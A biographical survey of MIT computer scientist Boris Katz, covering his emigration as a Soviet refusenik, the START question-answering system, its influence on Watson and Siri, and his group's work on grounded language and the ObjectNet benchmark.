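# Boris Katz: career and work at MIT

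## Who is Boris Katz, and how did he come to MIT?

Boris Katz (born 1947) is a computer scientist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) who works on getting computers to understand and use human language. He heads InfoLab, a research group in MIT's Computer Science and Artificial Intelligence Laboratory (CSAIL). He also created START, a program that answers questions asked in plain English. It went on the Web in 1993. His staff profile, MIT CSAIL's *Boris Katz*, lists more than 80 publications and two US patents.

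Katz's career is of interest partly because it spans so much of the field's history. When he began, researchers who wanted a computer to handle English mostly wrote out the rules of English for it, whereas today's programs learn the language from enormous quantities of text. Katz contributed ideas to Watson, the IBM system that won the quiz show *Jeopardy!* in 2011, and then became a critic of the talking assistants that his work had helped bring about.

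### Mathematics and first programs in Moscow

Katz comes from Kishinev, then the capital of Soviet Moldavia and now, as Chișinău, the capital of Moldova. He first used a computer in the 1960s, as an undergraduate studying mathematics at Moscow State University. In an interview with the journalist Will Knight, *The man who helped invent virtual assistants thinks they're doomed* (Knight, 2019), he recalled that the machine was a BESM-4, a Soviet mainframe that accepted only octal code. Octal numbers are in base eight, and each digit stands for three binary digits. To program the machine, students had to write out its elementary operations in these numbers.

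Katz's first project on the computer was a program to read, understand and solve mathematics problems. His second wrote poetry. Katz told Knight that he would stand in the machine room waiting for the next poem, that the poems' beauty stunned him, and that he decided on the spot to spend his life on intelligent machines and ways of communicating with them. He was recalling this about fifty years later, and the account includes no sample of the poems or explanation of how either program worked. Still, the two projects suggest a possible link to START, which both interprets language, as the first program had to, and produces it, as the second did.

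In 1975 Katz received the degree of candidate of physical and mathematical sciences, the lower of the Soviet Union's two research degrees. It required a thesis, and universities elsewhere generally treat it as equivalent to a PhD, as does his entry, *Boris Katz*, in the Mathematics Genealogy Project, a database of mathematicians and their advisers.

Katz's adviser was Evgenii Landis, a mathematician who worked chiefly on partial differential equations. Programmers know Landis for the AVL tree, which he and Georgy Adelson-Velsky published in 1962. It stores sorted items in a branching structure that rebalances itself whenever the two sides below any branching point differ in height by more than one level. This keeps the number of steps in a search proportional to the logarithm of the number of items, so doubling the collection adds only about one step. The Mathematics Genealogy Project doesn't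 list a title for Katz's thesis, and Landis's name alone doesn't show which of his interests it fell under.

### Leaving the Soviet Union

Katz also applied to emigrate in 1975. Soviet citizens needed the state's permission to leave, in the form of an exit visa, and the application had to include a letter from the applicant's employer. In the Miller Center's *Boris And Natalya Katz Oral History*, an interview from February 2009, his wife Natalya recalls losing her job as soon as she asked for her letter. The authorities refused the couple. They were allowed to reapply every six months, and each time they did, they received a card with the same wording, saying it was not possible "at this time". They had become refuseniks, the term for Soviet citizens, most of them Jewish, whom the state would not allow to emigrate.

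A colonel in the visa office told Katz that the official reason was his wife's past access to secret information. She had worked as a mathematician and programmer at a meteorological institute where some departments required a clearance. Katz guesses that those departments were looking into ways to change the weather, though he calls the guess pretty wild.

The Miller Center's printed timeline lists both spouses as working at the institute, which is probably a mistake. In the interview itself, the Katzes place only Natalya there, and the Jewish Telegraphic Agency's *Katzes Arrive in Boston*, a news report from the time, gives only her job as the reason for the refusal. The timeline is also unreliable on when Katz's relatives left. It lists his mother and both brothers as leaving in 1975, but Katz dates his older brother's application to 1976, and Penn's *A Soviet Enrolls at Harvard*, a Harvard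 student newspaper report from February 1976, places two brothers still in the Soviet Union. Katz had a job in 1978, since he mentions riding a train to it, but he doesn't name the employer.

Refusals of this kind were common and hard to contest. According to A Chronicle of Current Events' *Right to Leave, September 1977-November 1978 (51.16)* (1978), an issue of the underground Soviet human-rights bulletin, a deputy interior minister received a group of refusenik women in Moscow on 15 November 1978. He would not show them the workplace reports behind their refusals "on security grounds", and he told them that there was no maximum waiting time and would not be one. The same issue reports that officials turned down the poet Victor Nekipelov first over his invitation from abroad, then over his son's military service, and finally on security grounds, though he wrote that he had never had access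 to a secret. The stated reason in the Katz case may therefore have been the real one or just a convenient excuse. Katz suspects that the authorities also wanted their decisions to look random, so that nobody thinking of applying could count on the result.

His relatives were allowed to leave, which fits that suspicion and explains why he ended up in Cambridge, Massachusetts. His younger brother Mikhail, a gifted mathematician of 17, smuggled out an application to Harvard and got his exit visa in December 1975. According to Penn, the Harvard mathematician Neal Koblitz had vouched for him to the admissions committee. Their mother followed Mikhail to Cambridge. Their older brother, Victor, already a well-known mathematician, also got permission to leave and later became a professor at MIT.

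The case became known abroad because the Katzes' daughter Jessica, born in the autumn of 1977, had a digestive disorder and depended on American baby formula that visitors brought to Moscow in their luggage. Katz's mother spoke to anyone who would listen, and Action for Soviet Jewry, a campaigning group in Boston, took up the family's cause. Supporters sent thousands of letters to politicians, and Katz later met a teacher whose pupils had written 300 of them. In Moscow, Natalya joined a small group of women who unfolded posters beside the Kremlin wall. Plainclothes police took them away after about a minute and a half. Katz joined a later protest in front of KGB (security police) headquarters, where plainclothes men beat the demonstrators. Protesting was dangerous, and Ida Nudel, who had stood with Natalya at the first demonstration, spent years in exile in Siberia.

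Senator Edward Kennedy of Massachusetts visited the Soviet Union in September 1978 and raised the Katz family's case with the Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev. Around midnight one night, Kennedy came to refusenik scientist Alexander Lerner's Moscow flat, sent his KGB escort out of the room, took Katz into the kitchen and told him that the authorities had agreed to let the family go. Back in the United States, Kennedy announced that Brezhnev's government had promised visas to 18 families, including the Katzes, as Jewish Telegraphic Agency's *Kennedy Says 18 Soviet Families Will Be Allowed to Emigrate* records. The newspaper *Pravda* then denied that any deal existed, which Katz correctly took for face-saving. The visas came that autumn, with an order to leave the country by 4 December, as Jewish Telegraphic Agency's *Katz Family Given Exit Visas* reported.

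Katz says he doesn't know why Brezhnev agreed. His first guess is that Soviet officials expected Kennedy to run for president and wanted him to owe them a favor, a theory he had heard American reporters suggest in his living room.

The family flew out at the end of November, after the birth of a second daughter delayed them by some days. Émigrés bound for America normally waited three or four months in Rome for their papers. Kennedy's office had arranged the Katzes' American visas in advance, so they made the trip in two days, by way of Vienna and Zurich. About 300 people, including Kennedy, met them at the airport in Boston.

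### At MIT

A few days later, a large software company called and offered to help Katz find work. Kennedy had asked the company's president, a friend, to see what he could do. Katz turned the job down and, as he says in the Miller Center interview, "ended up going to MIT".

MIT CSAIL's own tribute to Kennedy, *Remembering Senator Kennedy*, goes further and says Katz accepted a position at MIT before the company's offer arrived. If so, MIT hired him within days of his landing, or before it. This is possible, but the tribute is imprecise about other details (it puts Katz's family at the Moscow meeting with Kennedy, whereas Natalya remembers being at home with the baby), so it is weak evidence for the exact order of events. Neither account gives a starting date or a first job title. By around 1980 he was certainly working on START in the MIT Artificial Intelligence Laboratory, one of the oldest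 research centres in the field.

On 1 July 2003, MIT merged that laboratory with the Laboratory for Computer Science to form CSAIL, the largest laboratory on the campus, according to Wikipedia's *MIT Computer Science and Artificial Intelligence Laboratory*. Katz's work changed less than the institution around him, and he became part of CSAIL along with START and InfoLab.

Katz is a principal research scientist, a senior rank on MIT's research staff. Someone in this post can lead a group and raise money for it but is not a member of the faculty. An InfoLab information sheet from MIT CSAIL calls him "Prof. Katz" as a courtesy. He appears to still hold the post. MIT CSAIL's *Sue Felshin*, a laboratory page last updated in January 2025, names him as InfoLab's lead, and *Boris Katz*, a page in the computer science bibliography dblp, lists new papers by him from 2025. He also belongs to the Center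 for Brains, Minds and Machines, a joint MIT-Harvard centre for the study of intelligence, where he has helped to lead the research on vision.

InfoLab studies how people learn language and connect it with what they see, and how a machine might use language to interact with people. Its projects include START, programs that use video to help work out what a sentence means, and programs that infer what someone else believes or intends. Its projects and members have changed over the years. In 2007 the group entered the question-answering contest at the Text Retrieval Conference, an annual event where research teams test their systems on the same questions. The authors listed in Webis' *Boris Katz*, another bibliography, include Felshin, Gregory Marton, Federico Mora and Yuan Kui Shen.

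The information sheet, from 2019 or later, shows a group more interested in vision and robots. Its research scientists were Andrei Barbu, Gary Borchardt, Felshin, Henry Lieberman and Xiaolan Zhou. The group also had three research specialists and engineers, and its eight graduate students included Yen-Ling Kuo, David Mayo and Candace Ross. Felshin appears at every stage, and she and Katz still jointly lead the START project.

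As a principal research scientist, Katz can supervise doctoral students. The Mathematics Genealogy Project lists three he supervised at MIT: Özlem Uzuner, who finished in 2005, Yuan Shen in 2011 and Ali Mohammad in 2012. The database relies on people submitting names, so he may have supervised more.

### Rules, data and language models

All these people work in natural language processing, the building of programs that analyse, produce or answer human language. "Natural" distinguishes languages like English and Russian from programming languages, whose designers made sure that every valid statement has exactly one meaning. In English, by contrast, a word like "book" can be a thing or an action, the same fact can be stated in a dozen ways, and speakers leave out whatever they expect the listener to know.

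One way to cope is to write the rules down. A programmer gives the computer a dictionary, with entries such as "senator" as a noun and "met" as a past form of "meet", and a grammar, with rules such as that a sentence can consist of a noun phrase followed by a verb phrase. Given "The senator met Katz", the program looks up the words, finds rules that fit them together, and produces a structure representing a meeting, with the senator as the one who did it and Katz as the other party. With further rules, it can recognise "Whom did the senator meet?" as the same structure with a gap, and fill the gap. When the program gets something wrong, the programmer can find and fix the faulty rule. But the program may fail to analyse a sentence that no rule covers, and every new rule can interfere with the old ones.

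The other way is to have the program learn from examples. In one version, people label many sentences with the correct analysis, and the program adjusts itself until it reproduces their labels and can extend them to sentences it hasn't seen. Nobody writes the grammar, and whatever grammar the program has is implicit in many numerical settings, which are much harder to inspect than a rule.

A language model is a program of the second sort, and it can do without the labels. Its task is to predict the next word of a text, and the text itself supplies the right answer. The simplest kind just counts. Suppose that "exit" occurs 1,000 times in a collection of newspapers and that "visa" comes next in 300 of those cases. The model then estimates

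P(visa | exit) = 300 / 1,000 = 0.3,

where the bar means "given". Multiplying such estimates along a sentence gives a probability for the whole of it. But one word of context is very little, and longer stretches soon become so rare that there is nothing to count. Modern language models therefore replace the table of counts with a neural network, a large formula with adjustable numbers in it, which takes in a long run of preceding words and gives a probability for every possible next one. Training nudges those numbers so as to reduce a penalty, the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the word that really came next. In base two, a probability of 0.5 costs 1 and a probability of 0.01 costs about 6.6, so confident mistakes are expensive. To write, the program picks a likely next word, adds it to the text and repeats.

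When Katz spoke to Knight in 2019, the model in the news was from OpenAI and had been trained on 8 million web pages. The chatbots that followed are much larger models of the same type, trained further on examples of good answers and on people's judgements of answers. START is older than these models and uses hand-written rules.

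## How does START answer questions, and what did it influence?

START stands for SynTactic Analysis using Reversible Transformations. "Reversible" means that the same grammar works in both directions. One part of the program turns English sentences into entries in a store of facts, called the knowledge base, and the other turns entries back into English. At first, START could answer questions only from sentences that someone had typed into it.

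### From a sentence to a reply

Katz wrote *Exploiting Lexical Regularities in Designing Natural Language Systems* (1988) with Beth Levin, a linguist who studies how a verb's meaning affects the sentences it can appear in. The paper gives a simple example in which someone types "Mary presented Paul with a gift."

START parses the sentence, meaning that it works out the grammatical structure and represents it as a tree. It then rearranges the tree into ternary expressions, which are triples of a subject, a relation and an object. "Mary", "present" and "Paul" make one triple. To fit the gift in, START uses that whole triple as the subject of a larger one, with the preposition "with" as the relation:

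`<<Mary present Paul> with gift>`

START stores tense, adverbs, negation and auxiliary verbs like "might" in a separate record attached to the triple. So "Gabriella might buy some stickers" becomes `<Gabriella buy stickers>`, with "might" in the attached record. This makes triples easy to compare, but a statement and its denial can share a triple and differ only in the attached record.

Now someone asks, "Whom did Mary present with a gift?" English puts the question word at the front, so START moves it back to where the answer would go: "Mary presented whom with a gift." It can then treat the question like any other sentence, which gives

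`<<Mary present whom> with gift>`

Here START treats "whom" as a blank and searches the knowledge base for an expression that matches the rest of the question. It finds the one about Mary and turns it back into English as "Mary presented Paul with a gift." A yes-or-no question such as "Did Mary present Paul with a gift?" has no blank, and START answers yes if it finds a match.

Many other language programs work with the trees themselves, but Katz says in *The Brains Behind Watson* (Hardesty, 2011) that triples are "much easier to understand, to store, and to match".

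### When the wording changes

But triples stay close to the wording of the sentence. START turns the question "To whom did Mary present a gift?" into `<<Mary present gift> to whom>`. The stored expression has "Paul" in place of "gift" and "with" in place of "to". The two don't match, so START can't answer the question, even though any English speaker would find it trivial.

Katz and Levin fix this with a rule that if A presents B with C, then A presents C to B:

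`<<A present B> with C>` → `<<A present C> to B>`

START can apply the rule as soon as it receives the sentence and store both versions. Or it can apply the rule only after a question fails to match, working backwards from the question, which avoids storing facts that nobody asks about.

Writing such rules verb by verb would take forever, and this is where Levin's linguistics helps. "Paul surprised the audience with his answer" implies that Paul's answer surprised the audience. The same goes for "amuse", "anger", "frighten", "impress" and more than a hundred verbs in all, and every one of them describes causing an emotional reaction. One rule therefore covers the lot:

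`<<A verb B> with C>` → `<C verb B>`, if the verb belongs to the emotional-reaction class

Another triple records that the answer was Paul's. The dictionary entry for "surprise" only has to give its class. The rule needs the condition at its end because "Mary presented Paul with a gift" has the same form as the sentence about Paul's answer. Without the condition, START would infer that the gift presented Paul.

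Verb classes also help with sentences that look alike but have different implications. "Sally ate a pear" implies that Sally ate, but "David dressed the baby" doesn't imply that David dressed, because "David dressed" means that he dressed himself. START has one rule for activity verbs like "eat" and "sweep" and another for grooming verbs like "dress" and "shave". If START is told only that Mary dressed the baby, it correctly replies "I don't know" when asked whether Mary dressed.

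The rules can work in chains. Suppose START has the sentence "Jan loaded the truck with hay" and someone asks whether there was hay on the truck:

1. The question becomes `<<hay be> on truck>`, which matches nothing.
2. One rule is that if someone loads hay on a truck, the hay is then on the truck. START therefore looks for `<<someone load hay> on truck>`, which also matches nothing.
3. Another rule is that loading a truck with hay involves loading hay on the truck. START looks for `<<someone load truck> with hay>`, finds Jan, and answers yes.

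The rule in step 3 works in only one direction. Spraying a wall with paint means spraying paint on the wall, but spraying paint on a wall may cover only a small patch of it.

Katz and Levin support their design with short dialogues like these. The dialogues show that the rules work on the cases they were written for, but not how often START would understand a stranger's question.

### From the laboratory to the Web

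Katz's first report on this work, in 1980, was about producing English. Two years later he and Patrick Winston, then director of the MIT Artificial Intelligence Laboratory, published "A Two-Way Natural Language Interface", which described a system that both understood and produced English. Winston also used START in his own research. By 1988, according to Katz and Levin, researchers at Stanford University and NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL) had used it too.

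JPL gave START an early public trial. When Voyager 2 flew past Neptune in 1989, reporters in the laboratory's press room could ask START questions about the spacecraft, according to MIT CSAIL. The account doesn't give the number of questions reporters asked or how many START answered correctly.

START went on the Web in December 1993, and MIT CSAIL describes it as the first question-answering system there. An abstract in *Natural Language Processing for the World Wide Web* (1997), a set of symposium papers, puts its use at hundreds of thousands of questions in three years. A later version of the text, Katz (1997), in *From Sentence Processing to Information Access on the World Wide Web*, raises this to millions in seven years. (The page still carries its 1997 date, but someone must have updated it around 2000.)

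START's website was still online in July 2026, though that doesn't prove the system still answers questions well. MIT CSAIL's *How START works* says Katz's group is continuing to develop the system, but that statement is undated.

### Pointing to what START can't analyse

The Web was too large for people to type into START one sentence at a time. Katz also didn't expect programs to understand whole texts soon, because they would have to follow references from one sentence to another and use common sense to fill in what the text leaves unsaid.

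He and Winston had a way around this. *Natural Language Annotations* (Katz, 1997) explains it using two paragraphs about the discovery of Neptune. A person writes a sentence describing the paragraphs, such as "John Adams discovered Neptune using mathematics." START parses this sentence, called the annotation, rather than the paragraphs themselves, and stores its ternary expressions with a pointer to the paragraphs. When someone asks "Who discovered Neptune?", START matches the question to the annotation in the usual way, follows the pointer and displays the paragraphs.

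The annotation in this example isn't quite true. According to the paragraphs, Adams and the French mathematician Urbain Leverrier each calculated where the planet should be, and two astronomers in Berlin then saw it. The error does little harm, because the annotation only has to lead the reader to the right passage. So when someone asks "Did Adams discover Neptune?", START supplies a passage and leaves the reader to decide, rather than really answering the question.

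Since START doesn't have to analyse the material, the pointer can also lead to a photograph, a sound recording or a procedure for the computer to run. An annotation can also contain blanks, so a single one meaning roughly that some number of people live in some city can serve a whole table of populations. With the verb rules and a list of synonyms, START can also match it to "How many people reside in Chicago?"

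*Annotating the World Wide Web* (Katz, 1997) proposed annotating everything online in English. Katz compared the result to a good reference librarian, who can find the right book without understanding all of it. Thousands of people would write the annotations, and because they would write in English, they wouldn't need training in a special notation.

Much of the Web's factual information is already in tables or a similar format, and the group built Omnibase for this kind of information. Katz (2002) and seven colleagues, including Sue Felshin and Jimmy Lin, described it as a way to treat different websites as collections of objects, properties and values. For the question "When was Angela Merkel born?", START identifies Angela Merkel as the object and date of birth as the property, and Omnibase runs a small program written for a particular website to fetch the value, which is the date. Katz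 and Lin (2003), in *Organizing and Accessing a Comprehensive Knowledge Base Using the World Wide Web*, call the combination of sites a "virtual database".

Omnibase also supplies START with lists of names, so START can recognise a film title or a foreign city in a question. But some questions don't fit the scheme. The answer to "How can I get from Boston to New York?" depends on two objects, so START needs a more general annotation for it.

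Other questions require several lookups. To answer "When was the president of France born?", START uses the grammar of the question to find the smaller question inside it, "Who is the president of France?" It answers that one, puts the name into the original question and looks up the date of birth. The two facts can come from different websites.

### Where the method breaks

The group has been open about the weaknesses. Katz, Borchardt and colleagues (2006), in *Information Access Using Natural Language*, list four:

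- There is too much information for one research group to annotate.
- Only trained people can add knowledge, because each new website needs its own program to extract the data.
- Many facts don't appear anywhere in so many words, and someone or something has to infer them.
- Websites change their layout, and the extraction programs then stop working.

Of these, the need for trained people most undermines Katz's 1997 plan. Writing an annotation in English may be easy, but nine years later the thousands of volunteers had not solved the problem.

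START trades breadth of coverage for precision, the share of its answers that are appropriate. The other usual measure is recall, the share of all appropriate answers that a system finds. If a program gives four answers, three of them appropriate, and ten appropriate answers exist, its precision is 75 per cent and its recall is 30 per cent. *A Natural Language Interface for Mobile Devices* (Katz, Borchardt and colleagues, 2018) claims very high precision for START but doesn't give a figure.

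IBM's work on Watson provides better numbers for the general approach. *Building Watson* (Ferrucci, Brown and colleagues, 2010) describes a search of 20,000 random *Jeopardy!* clues for relations that appeared in Freebase, a large database of facts. A few common relations did not cover most clues. Even a program that was very good at spotting the most frequent relations could use them to help answer at most about 25 per cent of the clues. In practice, Watson could look up the answer in a database for fewer than 2 per cent.

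The IBM team also compared a program that searched text with one that looked for answers in a database. The database program's confidence was a better guide to whether its answers were right, but it covered few clues, and the text search did better when both had to answer every clue. START has much the same trade-off, although the comparison didn't test START, and *Jeopardy!* clues are deliberately roundabout, unlike a question such as "What is the population of Chicago?"

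Katz's group has since automated some of the work. A newer program, WikipediaBase, treats the summary boxes and section headings of Wikipedia articles as properties, so people don't have to annotate each article. But a question may be worded differently from the label for its answer, as when the answer to "Where did Einstein study?" is in a box labelled "alma mater". The group collected more than 15,000 questions from the public and used them to train a program to choose the right answer from a list of candidates. START now relies partly on learning from examples to handle these differences in wording, where hand-written rules were hardest to extend.

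### What Watson took from START

Shortly before Watson's matches were broadcast in February 2011, IBM credited Katz's team with two contributions: breaking a question into simpler ones, and the object-property-value model. In his interview with Hardesty, Katz named ternary expressions as a third.

Ferrucci and colleagues describe something similar to each of these in Watson. To answer one of their clues, Watson had to identify which of the four countries without diplomatic relations with the United States is farthest north. It first found the four countries and then determined which was farthest north, much as START handles the question about the French president's birthday. Watson also searched databases of triples, but triples are a common way to store facts, so their use in Watson doesn't prove that they came from START.

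Katz's ideas had at least a clear way to reach IBM. His group and IBM's question-answering group both received money from AQUAINT, a US government research programme, and Katz co-wrote a 2009 report with the IBM team on how the field should share its work. Ferrucci and colleagues thank him by name among their academic partners, but they don't mention START, and for detailed parsing they cite the work of Michael McCord, an IBM researcher. Watson seems to have used Katz's ideas but not his program.

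Katz told Hardesty that "pretty much everything" in Watson had been invented by the middle of the government programme. This may be true of the individual components, but they were not enough to play *Jeopardy!* well. IBM's earlier system, PIQUANT, had come partly out of AQUAINT and was among the best of its time. After the Watson team spent four weeks adapting it to *Jeopardy!*, it got 13 per cent of 500 random clues right, and only 47 per cent of the small fraction it was most confident about. By 2010, Watson could attempt 70 per cent of clues and get about 85 per cent of those right.

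Ferrucci and colleagues attribute the improvement mainly to the way Watson combined more than 100 techniques. It generated several hundred possible answers to a clue, gathered evidence for the promising ones, and learned from past clues how much weight to give each kind of evidence. Katz largely agrees. He told Hardesty that IBM had carried out the known techniques "an order of magnitude better than everyone else", and that the most important part of the design was its ability to judge between candidate answers. START's ternary expressions and rules don't make that judgment, so Katz's contribution to Watson was one of many and probably not the decisive one.

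### Was START an inspiration for Siri?

MIT CSAIL makes a stronger claim about Siri, Apple's voice assistant: that technology from Katz's group was "a major inspiration" for it.

Katz, Gary Borchardt, Felshin and Federico Mora developed StartMobile in 2006 and 2007, with some funding from the phone maker Nokia, to let people control a phone in ordinary English. A user could ask who they knew at a certain company, look up an appointment, take a picture, or set a reminder on someone else's phone. In one of their examples, the user sets a reminder for their mother to take her medicine at 3 pm.

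START began processing each request on its server and, where necessary, passed it to the phone in Moebius, a simplified form of English that Borchardt designed. Moebius could leave part of a request's meaning unresolved. For example, "Is Carl at IBM?" might be about where Carl works or where he currently is, and START may have no way to tell. The phone, which had Carl's employer in its contacts, interpreted the question as being about his job and included that interpretation in its reply so that the user could spot a misunderstanding.

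This is a lot like Siri, and it came first. The company that made Siri was a few months old in May 2008. Apple bought the company in 2010, soon after the app's release, and built Siri into the iPhone about a year later.

Tom Gruber, who founded Siri with Adam Cheyer and Dag Kittlaus, traces it in *Intelligent UI* to Cheyer's earlier work at SRI, a research institute in California. He describes problems the team had to solve, such as interpreting vague spoken requests and combining services like Yelp and OpenTable to book a restaurant, but he doesn't mention MIT, START or StartMobile. His account is short and meant to present his own work, so the omission doesn't show that the team had never heard of StartMobile. Still, MIT CSAIL's profile of Katz includes no statement from anyone at Siri to support its claim.

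Katz and his co-authors wrote more cautiously in 2018 that StartMobile "foreshadowed" Siri. The dates and features of the two systems support this. Their resemblance isn't enough to show whether StartMobile also inspired Siri, which depends on what Cheyer, Gruber and Kittlaus had seen and used.

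## What has his group found about vision, language and the brain?

START can match the word "apple" in a question to the same word in its knowledge base without any information about what an apple looks like. Since the mid-2010s, much of Katz's research has been on grounded language, in which words are connected to things that people see, hear or do. An earlier attempt in this direction was a 2003 paper by Katz and three colleagues, listed in the bibliography dblp, on answering questions about moving objects in surveillance videos.

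### The centre and the partnership with Barbu

The Center for Brains, Minds and Machines (CBMM), the joint MIT-Harvard centre to which Katz belongs, supported much of this work. The US National Science Foundation has funded CBMM. According to MIT CSAIL, Katz co-leads the centre's research on visual intelligence and is its co-coordinator for technology and knowledge transfer.

His most frequent collaborator is Andrei Barbu, a research scientist in InfoLab. Their first joint paper in dblp is from 2015. Their papers include no account of how the partnership began, but their skills complemented each other. Barbu had already worked with other researchers on a program that checks whether a sentence is true of a video, and Katz had spent decades turning sentences into structures that a computer could check.

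*Do You See What I Mean?*, a 2015 paper with Yevgeni Berzak as first author, deals with ambiguous sentences. The task is to pick the meaning that fits a given video.

Most of the group's later papers also have a student or junior colleague as first author. Katz is usually listed near the end, where computer scientists tend to put the people who led or supervised the work, but the papers rarely make clear exactly how much he contributed.

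### Learning language from captioned videos

Programs that learn to interpret sentences often need people to write the meaning of each training sentence in logical notation. Ross, Barbu and colleagues (2018), in *Grounding language acquisition by training semantic parsers using captioned videos*, tried to replace those hand-written meanings with videos.

Their program is a semantic parser, which takes in a sentence and produces a list of conditions that the scene must meet. For "The woman walks by the table with a yellow cup", the list is:

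`woman(x), table(y), cup(z), yellow(z), walk(x), near(x, y), hold(x, z)`

Each letter stands for something in the scene. The woman, x, is walking near a table, y, and holding a yellow cup, z. The words alone don't show whether the cup is in her hand or on the table.

During training, the parser receives only short videos and sentences that are true of them. It learns as follows:

1. The parser proposes many possible meanings for the sentence, using a few general grammar rules and a dictionary that it extends as it goes along.
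2. For each proposed meaning, a vision system searches the video for people and objects that meet the conditions. It draws boxes around possible objects in every frame, links the boxes into tracks, and checks whether the tracks move as a word like "walk" requires.
3. The vision system returns a score for how likely the proposed meaning is to be true of the video.
4. The parser adjusts itself to prefer meanings that fit the video.

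The parser ranks meanings by a weighted sum, θ · φ(s, p). Here φ(s, p) is a list of numbers describing sentence s and proposed meaning p, and θ is the list of weights. If the meanings that fit the video don't rank far enough above the ones that don't, the weights change:

θ ← θ + (average φ of the meanings that fit) − (average φ of the meanings that don't)

Too many meanings fit each video. "There is an object" is true of almost any video, and dropping a condition never makes a meaning less likely to be true. The parser could therefore learn to treat most words as meaningless. It could also make the opposite mistake and give a word a new meaning to suit each video. Ross and colleagues gave the parser two extra features that count empty words and new meanings, so that it could learn to avoid both mistakes.

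Their collection had 401 videos of people doing things like picking up a chair or putting down a toy car. Workers on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online jobs, wrote the 1,200 captions, which contain only 169 different words. The parser trained on 720 captions and was tested on 360 new ones, which it had to interpret without the videos.

The scores below are F1 scores, which combine precision and recall into one number between 0 and 1. The last column allows one wrong condition per sentence.

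| What the parser trained on | Exact match | One error allowed |
|---|---:|---:|
| Hand-written meanings | 0.846 | 0.939 |
| Videos | 0.201 | 0.591 |
| Videos, checking only which objects are present | 0.046 | 0.367 |
| Hand-written meanings, shuffled between sentences | 0.136 | 0.349 |
| Videos, shuffled between sentences | 0.000 | 0.104 |

The parser that learned from video did much worse than the one that learned from hand-written meanings. Ross and colleagues describe its performance as far beyond chance. This is fair for the looser measure, but on exact matches it did only slightly better than a parser trained on the wrong meanings. The third row is more encouraging because it shows that the parser was learning from actions and positions as well as from which objects were present.

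The looser measure can also be too lenient. For "She places the toy car down on the table", the parser correctly found a person, a toy car and a table, but it missed the verb and put the person *in* the toy car. This still counts as a near miss. Exact matching is too strict, since it rejects a correct meaning that an annotator would have written differently.

Some of the errors came from the vision system, which often missed small objects in people's hands. Others would be hard for any passive learner to avoid, because every video of someone picking something up also shows them touching it.

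Ross and colleagues compare the parser's situation to that of a child, who also hears sentences without seeing their logical structure. But the parser started with grammar rules, 98 dictionary entries and a list of possible conditions, so it didn't have to discover the concept of picking something up.

A library record for Candace Ross's 2018 master's thesis, *Grounded semantic parsing using captioned videos*, lists Katz as the only other contributor, which probably means he supervised it.

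The group has also extended its work on language and perception to robots. In 2020 Yen-Ling Kuo, Katz and Barbu published work on robots that follow commands in ordinary language. A 2021 paper led by Ravi Tejwani, *Social Interactions as Recursive MDPs*, dealt with robots that have social goals. A Markov decision process (MDP) is a standard mathematical model of choosing a sequence of actions to earn a reward. "Recursive" means that one robot's goals can depend on its estimate of another's.

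### ObjectNet

Unreliable object recognition had held the parser back, even though recognition programs scored very well on ImageNet, the field's main test. ImageNet's photographs come from websites where people share pictures they like. The chairs in them are usually upright, in a typical room and seen from a typical angle. A program can do well by relying on these patterns, then fail to recognize a chair lying on its side in a bathroom.

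*ObjectNet* (Barbu, Mayo and colleagues, 2019) is a test that removes many of these clues. It has 50,000 photographs of 313 kinds of household object, and 113 of those kinds are also in ImageNet. Barbu and David Mayo are joint first authors, and Katz is again the last author.

The team asked Mechanical Turk workers to photograph things in their homes. An app on the worker's phone displayed the name of an object, a room and a camera angle, along with an animated box turning into the required position. The worker lined up the object with the box. The app chose at random from four kinds of room, three camera angles and 50 rotations. It didn't show a picture of the object, because workers might then have looked for one just like it.

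Nearly 6,000 workers sent in 95,824 photographs, and the team threw out about 48 per cent of them. Many workers who didn't have the object had photographed a picture of it on a screen.

ObjectNet has no training photographs, and its licence forbids using the test photographs to adjust a program. Each photograph has a red border one pixel wide so that researchers can check whether it is in someone's training data.

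Barbu and colleagues tested six leading programs from 2012 to 2018, all trained on ImageNet. On the 113 shared kinds of object, their accuracy was 40 to 45 percentage points lower than on ImageNet. The newer programs did better on both tests, but the gap stayed about the same.

The random positions seem to explain much of the drop. The accuracy of ResNet-152, a program from 2016, varied between the best and worst settings by about 15 points for background, 20 for rotation and 15 for camera angle. When the team counted only the favourable settings, its accuracy returned most of the way to ImageNet levels.

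The team also made one exception to its own licence and retrained the last layer of ResNet-152 on some of the ObjectNet photographs. Eight examples of each object raised accuracy from 29 to 39 per cent, whereas eight examples had typically added about 37 points on 11 other collections. With 64 examples, accuracy reached only 50 per cent, so familiarity with the style of the photographs was evidently not enough for high accuracy.

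The computer scientist Ali Borji thought part of the drop had a simpler cause. In *ObjectNet Dataset* (2020), he pointed out that many of the photographs show several objects, whereas an ImageNet photograph usually shows one. A program that answers "table" when the official answer is the banana on the table gets no credit. He drew boxes around the objects in all 18,574 photographs of the shared kinds and gave the programs only what was inside the boxes.

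Cropping the photographs raised accuracy by 20 to 30 points in Borji's before-and-after comparison. For bananas, accuracy rose from 27 to 70 per cent. But his programs had done worse than Barbu's on the uncropped photographs, so the gain over Barbu's original results was only 10 to 15 points. Borji calculated that even if the full 30 points applied to the original results, a gap of at least 15 points would remain. In the later version of his study, *Contemplating real-world object classification* (2021), he still concluded that the programs "suffer drastically" on ObjectNet.

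Borji's result shows that the original figure combined two difficulties, recognising an object and identifying which object the question is about. Cropping doesn't separate them perfectly because it also removes much of the background, which ObjectNet varies on purpose. Borji also found some wrong labels and some objects that people would struggle to name.

Newer programs have largely closed the gap. The top-scoring model in *Perception Encoder* (2025), a paper on models for images and video, gets 88.2 per cent on the 113 shared kinds of object, 79.0 per cent on all 313, and 85.4 per cent on ImageNet's full set of 1,000 categories. Two other models in the comparison score within a point of it on the shared objects.

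Barbu and colleagues expected the benefits of more data to level off, and suggested that the next big improvement might come from designs that deal directly with rotation, viewpoint and background. The model in *Perception Encoder* learned from 5.4 billion images with accompanying text, then from 22 million videos. Its success suggests that Barbu and colleagues underestimated what more and different data could do, although its design also differs from those of the 2018 models.

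People may still recognize objects better than models do. Seven people scored about 95 per cent in a preliminary test, but they were saying which objects were present in a scene, a different task from giving one label. ObjectNet also remains useful as a test, and *Finetune Like You Pretrain* (2026) includes it in research on making models more robust.

The 2019 paper left open what makes a photograph hard for people. Mayo, Katz, Barbu and three colleagues returned to this question in 2023 with *How hard are computer vision datasets?*, which measures an image's difficulty by how long someone needs to look at it.

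### Do reconstructions really come from the brain?

Katz, Berzak and other colleagues used readers' eye movements to predict their native language (2017) and to assess how well they knew a language (2018). More recently, Katz's group has studied brain recordings.

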